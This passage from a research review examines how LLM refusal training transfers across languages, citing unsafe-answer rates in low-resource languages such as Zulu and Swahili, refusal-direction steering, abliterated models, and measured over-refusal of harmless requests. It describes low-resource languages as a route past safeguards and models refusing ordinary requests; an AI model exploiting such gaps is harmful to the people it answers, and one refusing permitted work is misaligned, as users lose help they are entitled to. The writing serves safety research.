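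The prompts differed too. Li and colleagues gave the models unfinished text to continue, as in pretraining, so the models never had to follow an instruction. Shen and colleagues sent instructions to a model that mostly couldn't follow them in any language.

Li and colleagues also tested only languages that the toxicity classifier supported, none of them comparable to Kamba or Igbo, so toxicity training might have done no better in Kamba than refusal training did. But the choice of languages can't explain the difference in Chinese and Spanish, which both teams tested. The training methods and datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the behavior being trained. It does fit other work that Li and colleagues describe, in which preference training in English carried over to other languages for summarization but made question answering in them worse.

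### English alone or several languages

Meta concluded from its own experiments on refusals that "safety knowledge in English does not readily transfer to other languages" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It called for high-quality safety data in each language, though some languages benefited from transfer while others needed more data of their own. Meta hasn't released its safety data, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Researchers have since run similar experiments on open models, and the results depend heavily on the model.

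In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave two models extra refusal training, either in English only or in English and several other languages. They changed only a small set of parameters that they had linked to refusals. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, English-only training lowered the average unsafe rate across languages from 3.80% to 1.16% on a translated version of AdvBench and from 12.32% to 3.87% on MultiJail. Including the other languages lowered the rates further, to 0.19% and 2.29%.

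After safety training in English alone, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had unsafe rates of 5.88% on AdvBench and 23.39% on MultiJail, compared with 1.82% and 8.29% when the training included other languages. The paper gives several very different MultiJail rates for Qwen before this training, so it's unclear whether the English training lowered the rate. But the same English data, used in the same way, left Qwen with six times the other model's unsafe rate on MultiJail.

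Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared a small and a large model from one family. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, for training with DPO. They began with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals someone else had disabled by editing the parameters. The test had 1,400 requests per language. These are the average unsafe rates:

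| Training data | Number of examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

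The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text than Kamba. Even so, after English-only training the 70B model had an unsafe rate of 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training in all twelve languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. Some of that improvement could come from having twelve times as many examples.

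In the 8B model, training on all twelve languages gave the highest unsafe rate in the low-resource group, higher than training on English alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the balanced mix as the best for both models, but their figures for the 8B model support this only for the high-resource languages. The most likely reason is that the 8B model often switched languages, while the 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question. After English-only training, the 8B model's share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it replied to Slovenian requests in English, as InstructGPT used to do with German questions, it could use the refusals it had just learned in English. Slovenian speakers would then be protected, but by refusals in a foreign language.

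They also trained the 8B model in one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. The unsafe rate across the twelve languages averaged 2.5% after training in English and 20.8% after training in Latvian. After Latvian training, the rate in English was 35.0%. English training worked better even for Latvian, leaving an unsafe rate of 6.2%, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. The effect was much milder than the one seen with LLaMA2 in Kamba, but it again suggests that a model learns refusals less well from a language it knows less well.

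RefusEU may make English training look more effective than it is, because its edited Llama models had been through Meta's multilingual safety training before someone disabled their refusals. The models may have retained what they had learned about recognizing harmful requests in Spanish. English examples could then have restored refusals in several languages, which is easier than teaching them for the first time. That might explain why English training cut the 8B model's unsafe rate in Spanish from 73.5% to 0.4% but lowered LLaMA2's harmful rate in Spanish by only 6 points. Gemma and Qwen had also had safety training before the experiments began. Of these refusal experiments, the one on LLaMA2 best shows the effect of teaching refusals from scratch in English, but it used the weakest model.

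### Languages left out of the training

A model trained to refuse in several languages might learn to refuse in languages missing from its safety training too. Miao and colleagues tested this on Gemma by leaving one language at a time out of the safety data. On MultiJail, the average unsafe rate in the omitted language fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. The drop was larger in Nepali, from 13.65% to 2.86%, than in Bengali, from 13.02% to 7.30%.

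Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, dispensed with written refusals and had the model teach itself. For a harmful request in Bengali, the training works like this:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the Bengali request, the same request in English, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
2. Another copy, the student, gets only the Bengali request.
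3. Training changes the student so that its predictions for each next token come closer to the teacher's.

In symbols, training lowers the average over the tokens of an answer of

wₜ · KL( p_S(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_T(· | x, x_en, C, y₍<ₜ₎) ).

Here p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, x is the Bengali request, x_en is its English version, C is the instruction, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The weight wₜ is larger when the teacher's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and the student's differ from them, which tends to happen at the words that turn an answer into a refusal.

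The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then had these failure rates on MultiJail in the six languages it hadn't practiced:

| Language | Before | Ordinary supervised training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.54% | 3.49% | 1.27% |
| Vietnamese | 13.65% | 2.86% | 1.59% |
| Korean | 17.46% | 4.76% | 1.27% |
| Thai | 10.79% | 0.63% | 1.90% |
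| Swahili | 69.52% | 50.79% | 4.13% |
| Javanese | 39.37% | 6.35% | 5.08% |

Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as failures, so these aren't exactly rates of unsafe answers, though they report that few of Llama's failures were invalid. After training on supervised refusals in four other languages, the model still failed on about half the Swahili requests, but after self-distillation in the same four languages it failed on very few. The model could evidently already refuse a request that came with an English version, and self-distillation taught it to refuse without one. This model, at least, could already produce refusals but had not connected them to Swahili requests.

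Llama's average failure rate over the ten MultiJail languages rose from 2.03% to 6.98% when the teacher lacked the instruction to reason in English, and to 8.00% when it lacked the English request. The rate was highest, at 11.55%, when the teacher was given a ready-made refusal.

After one version of the training, Qwen3-8B still failed on 63.81% of Swahili requests, but it gave invalid answers to 57.14% of requests and harmful answers to only 6.67%. The model reasoned safely in English but then couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili. Refusal training doesn't fix that, and the pretraining explanation seems right here.

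For the broadest of these experiments, *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (October 2026) built MSafeTemp, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, without human translators. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with blanks, translates the rest, and fills the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produces a harmless request with almost the same wording. The training set covers 44 languages and the test set covers 60, so 16 languages appear only in the test set.

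The researchers first fine-tuned three open models on examples and then applied DPO. The average unsafe rates, leaving out English, were:

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 other languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit carried over. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned a way of refusing that transfers across languages. The average slightly overstates the transfer, though, because several of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. Zulu and Hausa are better tests, and their results were among the weakest. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Llama's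 rate in Zulu fell further, from 26.9% to 6.4%, but that was still its highest rate in any language after training.

Including a language in the training did not always make a model safer in that language either. Amharic was one of the 44 training languages, but Olmo's unsafe rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, while Apertus's fell from 31.8% to 1.3%.

Unsafe rates depend so much on the grader that it's safer to compare results within a study than between studies. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and measured unsafe rates of 49.52% in Bengali and 37.78% in Swahili for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model on the same requests with a different grader and found an average of 4.3% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

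### What the extra refusals cost

Safety training can lower a model's unsafe rate while making it less useful. Some researchers therefore also measured *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

Deng and colleagues found this trade-off in 2023 when they tried to make ChatGPT safer. Their method, Self-Defence, had a language model write safety examples in English and translate them into other languages, which avoided collecting examples by hand in languages such as Javanese. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on a mix of these examples and ordinary questions and answers. Its rate of unsafe answers fell, but it did worse on general tests in several languages as the share of safety examples grew.

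Some later methods have limited this side effect. After Qin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B by self-distillation, it scored 48.16% on a multilingual version of MMLU, against 48.17% before. Ordinary supervised training on refusals cut the score to 17.65%, worse than guessing, so its low rates of unsafe responses in some languages came from a badly damaged model. Exam scores don't measure whether a model has become too cautious. Miao and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After their full multilingual training, the refusal rate on these requests fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. They don't report these figures for English-only training.

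The RefusEU results are harder to judge because the preferred answer in its training data is always a refusal, and the main tests include no harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models' exam scores did change by no more than about a point. Neuwinger and colleagues later used MultiJail to test a public Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU. They found unsafe rates between 0.0% and 0.1% at every resource level, although RefusEU's twelve training languages don't include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. This could be nearly perfect transfer, or the model could be refusing far too much.

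MSafeTemp measures over-refusal in each language, using the harmless twins of its harmful requests. These are the averages outside English:

| Model | Before training | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

Supervised training made all three models refuse more harmless requests, and DPO reversed most or all of the increase in Apertus and Llama. The true rates of these refusals may be lower, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless. The training also hurt arithmetic. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4%.

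The training lowered Olmo's unsafe rate in Swahili from 20.3% to 1.0%, but afterward Olmo refused 45.1% of the harmless requests in Swahili, up from 0.3%. Llama, trained on the same data, cut its unsafe rate in Swahili from 16.8% to 2.6%, while its over-refusal stayed just under 6%.

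## Where refusal breaks down inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The film chatbot, for example, might reveal an ending in Portuguese because it didn't detect that the user was asking for one, or because detecting this didn't lead it to withhold the ending. In open models, researchers can try to tell these failures apart by examining the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. They have found that models often detect harm in low-resource languages, though more weakly than in English, and that in some models much of the failure occurs after detection.

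### Recognizing harm and refusing

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined activations at the end of the user's request and at the standard markers between the request and the answer. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the markers clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings didn't always match, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

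Strengthening the harmfulness signal also had the opposite effect on the models' replies from strengthening the refusal signal, in a task designed to tell the two apart. This difference in effect is better evidence than the clusters alone.

The distinction may differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal depends on a harm signal in two of the four models it covers. In a third, refusal seems to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth is unclear.

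A model has to understand a request before it can recognize harm in it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four small open models could identify the goal of 99.2% of requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the lower-resource languages, depending on the language. Larger models did so for 60.1% to 94.7%. Many of the smallest models' failures therefore probably start with not understanding the request.

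### How researchers estimate a refusal direction

To measure the signal behind refusal, researchers give a model many harmful and many harmless requests and compare the average activations:

r = mean of h(x) over harmful requests − mean of h(x) over harmless requests

Here h(x) is the list of activations for request x at one chosen layer and token, and r is the refusal direction. If each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones, r would be the harmful average minus the harmless one, or (2, 0). The second number in r is 0 because both groups have the same average there. The score h(x) · r / ‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, measures how far a new request lies along r. A request with activations (2.5, 8) scores 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1.

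This subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of requests, including those unrelated to harm. The studies below mostly took harmful requests from lists such as AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. If the two sets also differ in style or subject, r will partly reflect that.

The same subtraction is also ambiguous because models refuse most harmful English requests, so the result could capture recognition of harm, refusal or a mixture. Some researchers call it a refusal direction and others a harmfulness direction. They can test whether this direction, r, affects behavior by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the model refuses more often.

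### Similar directions in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind XSafety, estimated these directions in English and 13 other languages. They used Google Translate to build PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless requests in all 14 languages, with 572 harmful test requests in each.

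The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, and strengthening the English one also made models refuse more often in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Languages therefore seem to share at least part of the mechanism that produces refusals in these models.

So why did the models still answer more harmful requests outside English? Wang and colleagues concluded that they separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly there. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from requests in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. The score is the average of

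(b − a) / max(a, b).

It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. These are the results for two of the models:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Gemma-2-9B: compliance | Gemma-2-9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
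| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

Llama and Qwen2.5-7B both separate harmful from harmless requests most clearly in English. But Llama separated them better in Yoruba than in German, even though it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the separation score even though the group isn't far from the harmless one. That may be right, but the score still can't explain Yoruba's high compliance in these two models.

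Another of their observations fits the recognition account better. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused. The answered requests looked like borderline cases that the models only partly registered as harmful.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so Ivanova added three more and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the compliance rates given earlier alongside her separation scores, and the last column shows compliance after she strengthened the English refusal direction.

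| Language | Compliance | Separation | Compliance after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Here compliance mostly rises as separation falls, which is what the recognition account predicts. Bashkir and Tajik are slightly out of order, but their separation scores are so close that the difference may be due to chance. Yoruba's score is far lower than the 0.288 Wang and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so a language's separation can vary a lot even within one model family.

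Strengthening the English direction tests the recognition account. If the model failed in Tajik only because it didn't register the harm, and would otherwise refuse as reliably as in Belarusian, then supplying the missing signal from English should restore nearly all the refusals. In Belarusian, compliance fell from 0.24 to 0.01, or by about 96%. It fell by only about 53% in Bashkir (from 0.88 to 0.41) and in Tajik (from 0.92 to 0.43).

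A signal estimated only from English requests made the model refuse about half of the Tajik requests it would otherwise have answered. The share of harmful requests it answered fell more in Tajik (49 percentage points) than in Belarusian (23), so part of the mechanism must be shared across languages. But the model still answered a large share of the harmful Tajik requests, so failure to recognize harm may not be the only problem. The model may also be worse at turning a harm signal into a refusal in Tajik.

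The remaining failures may have other explanations. The strengthening that was enough for Belarusian may have been too weak for Tajik, or Ivanova may have applied it at the wrong layer. She measured every language at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The two directions were more similar around layers 35 to 40, so the model may process harm in Bashkir in later layers.

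The compliance figures also include some confused answers. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24%, but the automatic classifier that graded the answers found harmful content in answers to only 16% of requests. Ivanova reports the effect of strengthening only on harmful requests, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

Ivanova also estimated directions from Bashkir and Tajik requests, but these had no reliable influence on refusal in any language, including the one they came from. Wang and colleagues had called the refusal direction universal across languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and Ivanova's results suggest that this qualification matters. If a model barely separates harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, the difference between their average activations may be mostly noise.

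### Harm signals that fall short of refusal

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) answer Wang and colleagues in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

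Aziz and colleagues estimated one direction in the models' activations from the ten high-resource languages, then scored requests in all 23 languages along it. The AUC (here the chance that a harmful request outscores a harmless one) was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values were far better than guessing. The activations contained information about harm even in languages where the models often didn't refuse.

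But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. In the two-number example, harmful requests averaged 3 and harmless ones 1. Suppose the model refuses when a score is above 2. If harmful requests in Swahili average 1.8 and harmless ones 0.4, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but most harmful requests are below the threshold. The AUC wouldn't reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

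This could resolve much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. The silhouette score compares distances between whole activations, which also vary with subject and wording, while Aziz and colleagues look only at the position along one direction. Requests could therefore form overlapping clusters and still be in roughly the right order along that direction. A shifted score would also explain why the harmful requests that models answered looked like borderline cases. It fits the behavior of commercial models too. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found that repeated attempts at the same request gave less consistent results in low-resource languages, as they would if the requests were near a threshold.

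In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, which suggests that its refusals in some languages depended little on whether a request was harmful. Some of these refusals may have been apologies for not understanding.

Aziz and colleagues then tried to use the information that was already there, without changing the models' parameters. For each low-resource language, they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to a small classifier's data from high-resource languages so that it could find a suitable threshold. When the classifier flagged a request as harmful, they strengthened the direction. Averaged over the three models and six languages, refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2% of harmful requests, and from 9.8% to 12.7% of harmless ones.

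About a third of harmful requests still didn't get a refusal. Aziz and colleagues sorted these failures by whether their classifier had missed the harm, or had flagged it and the model had answered anyway:

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Model answered despite strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

No single explanation of the failures fits all three models. In Gemma, strengthening the direction nearly always worked when the classifier caught the request. In Qwen it often didn't, much as Ivanova found in a larger model from the same family. These percentages don't cleanly separate recognition from refusal, because the researchers' classifier may have missed harm that the model detected.

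A classifier can find information about harm in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. "Action failures, not representation failures" is therefore a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the paper itself, Aziz and colleagues say more carefully that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

### Shared early, separate late

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They used better-matched requests, with a harmless counterpart for each harmful one, which reduces the risk that the direction measures differences in subject or style.

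In the middle of the model, the harm direction in English had a cosine of about 0.90 with those in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Recognition of harm was therefore largely shared across these languages. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, with a length of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English.

When the model actually refused, its activations changed mostly in the last layers, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, only zero to two were. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same drop. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this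 drop could be why refusal fails in one language and not another, although an overlap count doesn't prove it.

In a preprint from the company Gödel Machines, researchers strengthened the harm direction at every step as Sarvam wrote its answers. Sarvam then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. The sample was small, so the true figure for harmful requests could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. Most of the preprint's detailed results are for this one model.

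How much models share between languages may also depend on their architecture. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes refusal as language-independent in some architectures but not in others, where safety-related features are more closely tied to the particular language.

### Shared neurons and pathways

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found that under 0.3% of neurons were shared safety neurons, meaning they mattered for refusals both in English and in another language. Unsafe responses tended to be less common in languages that shared more of these neurons with English.

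In August 2026, Miao and colleagues extended this idea to connections between neurons, which they call safety pathways. For each language, they did the following:

1. They collected 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers.
2. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answers, and kept those that ranked in the top 3% of their layer for the refusals but not for the normal answers.
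3. They linked neurons in neighboring layers that tended to be active together, mainly on harmful requests.
4. They also linked two neurons if changing one had an unusually large effect on the other.

A language's shared pathways were the links it had in common with English. When Miao and colleagues disrupted these in Llama-3.1-8B, the average unsafe rate on AdvBench outside English rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Disrupting the same number of random links left it at 31.2%. The shared pathways therefore contribute to refusals, but a harmful answer in Swahili could still result from a failure either to recognize harm or to write the refusal. Miao and colleagues chose the neurons for their part in producing refusals, and some may help with the first step and others with the second.

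They then trained the models on refusals in English and other languages, changing only the parameters tied to the English safety pathways. In Llama, the unsafe rate on MultiJail fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. After training, the other languages shared more links with English, especially those that had shared few before.

The comparison with other ways of training on safety data shows how much the choice of parameters mattered. These are average unsafe rates on MultiJail across 12 languages, with LoRA being a common method that trains a small number of added parameters:

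| Parameters trained | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.93% | 31.91% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.61% | 8.96% |
| All parameters | 8.70% | 8.89% |
| LoRA | 2.54% | 5.94% |
| Safety pathways | 2.54% | 4.97% |

Miao and colleagues conclude that which parameters are trained matters more than how many. In Gemma, training random pathways helped little, but LoRA did exactly as well as training the safety pathways and didn't require finding them first. In Llama, training even random pathways produced most of the improvement, so the training examples probably mattered more than the choice of parameters. Training the safety pathways does have the advantage of changing under 1% of the model.

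It's also unclear whether either team has found the single place where refusals transfer between languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens, while Miao and colleagues searched the multilayer perceptrons and left attention unchanged. Both found parts that affected refusals in several languages, so the shared mechanism is probably spread across much of the model.

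### Models that nobody outside can inspect

The researchers who compared activations across languages used open models, mostly fairly small ones with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Outsiders can't measure activations in closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. The Stanford team found that closed models which refused one kind of harm tended to refuse others, and took this as a sign of a shared mechanism. But that result concerns kinds of harm rather than languages, and researchers can't tell from outputs alone whether a model failed to recognize a harmful request or recognized it and still didn't refuse.

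Another weakness is that most of the requests are translations from English. If a translation has lost the harmful part, a low harm score is correct. Ivanova checked her machine translations using her Russian and some background in Turkish and Farsi, which helps with Belarusian and Tajik. She was least confident in the Bashkir translations, and Bashkir was also the language in which the model separated harmful from harmless requests least clearly. Native speakers would need to check those translations before anyone could tell how much of that result comes from the model.

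## What partial transfer shows about predicting a model's dispositions

Suppose that before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had wanted to predict how often the model would answer harmful requests in Zulu, without testing it on any such requests. It could have tried four simple rules. Each is partly right, but none would have led it to expect the 53% rate that Yong and colleagues measured that October.

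### Four rules, tested against the results

| Rule | What follows for GPT-4 in Zulu | What a developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: refusal reaches every language the model understands | As safe as in English, if it understands Zulu | Test scores in each language |
| Training languages: refusal stays within the languages of the safety data | As unsafe as a version with no refusal training | The languages in the safety data |
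| Text share: transfer falls as a language's share of pretraining text falls | Less safe than in Italian, by an unknown amount | The languages in the pretraining text |
| Representation match: transfer follows how closely a language's internal representations match English | Less safe than in Italian if the match is worse, by an unknown amount | The model's activations on translated sentences |

The comprehension rule would have been easiest to apply, because OpenAI already had GPT-4's exam scores in many languages. It works well for Italian, in which GPT-4 refused over 99% of harmful requests. But in Swahili, GPT-4 scored only 7 points lower on MMLU than in English, while its unsafe rate was nearly seven times as high (6.35% against 0.95%). In Zulu, it gave 276 harmful answers that stayed on topic, so it must have understood those requests at least roughly.

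The training-language rule fits the LLaMA2 experiment of Shen and colleagues, in which refusal training in English had little effect in other languages. In other models, refusals carried over much more. After Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in 44 languages, its unsafe rate in 16 others fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, whereas the rule implies no change. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, so the rule would be more accurate if it also covered close relatives of the training languages. A developer can apply the rule before release, but outsiders can't unless they know which languages are in the safety data. The rule will often overestimate the danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

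The text-share rule predicts the broad order correctly. In both 2023 studies of GPT-4, the average unsafe rate was highest in the low-resource group. In Ivanova's test of Qwen2.5-14B, compliance also rose as Joshi and colleagues' resource class fell, from English (class 5) through Belarusian (class 3) and Yoruba (class 2) to Bashkir and Tajik (class 1). *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) covers a wide range of models fine-tuned in English to reduce bias and toxicity, and concludes that the amount of pretraining text best explains the differences between languages.

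However, English has by far the most text, and it was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested at Stanford. The rule also doesn't give an unsafe rate for any particular model. Bengali's share of the web is the same for every model, but on the same requests in Bengali, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 28.25% and GPT-4's was 12.70%. Anyone could have used the rule before a model's release, with public web statistics in place of the developer's own data, but only to rank languages roughly.

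The best evidence for the representation rule comes from toxicity training in English. Li and colleagues found that toxicity fell more in languages where mGPT was better at matching sentences with their translations. The same link appeared in two BLOOM models and Llama 2. Romance and Germanic languages did best, while languages with other scripts and little relation to English did worst. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) reports a similar link for ordinary tasks. In 30 of 33 comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B's representations matched English more closely on questions where its ability carried over to another language than on questions where it didn't. Only 8 of those differences were statistically significant.

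Bashkir is a counterexample to this rule. Its refusal direction hardly matched the English one at the layer Ivanova used, so strengthening the English direction should have had no effect on Bashkir requests, yet it cut compliance with them by about half. The match also peaks in later layers for Bashkir but around layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, so a developer who had to choose a layer before seeing any refusals could easily choose the wrong one. OpenAI could have measured the match in March 2023, using only harmless sentences, but the evidence connecting this match with safety training came later.

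The text-share and representation rules are hard to tell apart, because a model probably represents a language more like English when it has read more of it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) compares the neurons linked to safety in each pair of languages, using Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap was higher between high-resource languages than in pairs that included a low-resource language. Either rule could explain this pattern. To separate the two rules, researchers would need languages that have little text but that the model represents much like English, or the reverse.

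### Forecasting from earlier measurements

A developer can also measure how a model generalizes in one case and extrapolate to another. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models to pick the better of two answers to one kind of instruction, then tested them on another kind. It covered 69 such shifts, two of them from English to Spanish.

They wanted to distinguish poor transfer from poor ability, so they compared three accuracies on the new kind of instruction: Z with no training, S after training on the old kind, and T after training on the new kind itself. T is an estimate of what the model is capable of. From these they calculated

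elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

The same calculation works for refusals. In six lower-resource European languages, Krasnodębska and colleagues' 70B model handled 31.3% of harmful requests safely before training (Z), 90.9% after English-only training (S) and 99.2% after training in all twelve languages (T). Elicitation is therefore 90.9 / 99.2, or about 92%. English-only training improved the rate by 59.6 points, compared with 67.9 for training in all twelve languages, though the twelve-language model also saw twelve times as many examples.

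Clymer and colleagues chose 15 shifts for their benchmark, GENIES, because ordinary fine-tuning handled them badly. One was the shift from judging answers in English to judging them in Spanish. Although Spanish has plenty of text available, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters made only a little over half of the possible improvement in Spanish after training in English, assuming it could have learned to judge nearly all the Spanish answers correctly.

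Across all 69 shifts, T had almost no correlation with how well the model generalized. This is further evidence against the comprehension rule, although T was close to 100% for most shifts and so varied too little to predict much. Accuracy before any training was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.7.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted behavior from a model's state before fine-tuning. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on many others. They found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. If this worked for refusals across languages, a developer could estimate before safety training which harmful requests in Zulu the model would still answer afterward. An earlier result is discouraging,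 because LLaMA2's answers before safety training showed no sign of the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages that appeared afterward, although its activations might have.

Results from a small model don't always predict those from a larger one, though testing the small model first is cheaper. In *Generalization Analogies*, results from the 7B and 13B LLaMA models correlated at 0.90 and 0.95 with those from the 30B model. Refusals in several languages were less predictable. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained in all twelve languages instead of English alone, their 70B model was much safer in the lower-resource languages, but their 8B model was less safe in them. A developer who had tested only the 8B model would have concluded that adding languages made models less safe.

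Results from other companies' models can also help predict how safely a model will behave. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford left one model family out of their data, then predicted which requests it would handle safely from how often other families had handled the same request safely in the same language. This lookup had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.834 for their own formula. But the lookup needs results in the language concerned. For a language nobody has tested, the formula did much better than the lookup, with an AUC of 0.875.

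Miao and colleagues provide the basis for another kind of forecast, one based on the training process. Let g_en be the gradient of the loss on English refusals, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and let g_sw be the same for Swahili. A small training step of size η in English moves the parameters by −η g_en. To a first approximation, the Swahili loss then changes by

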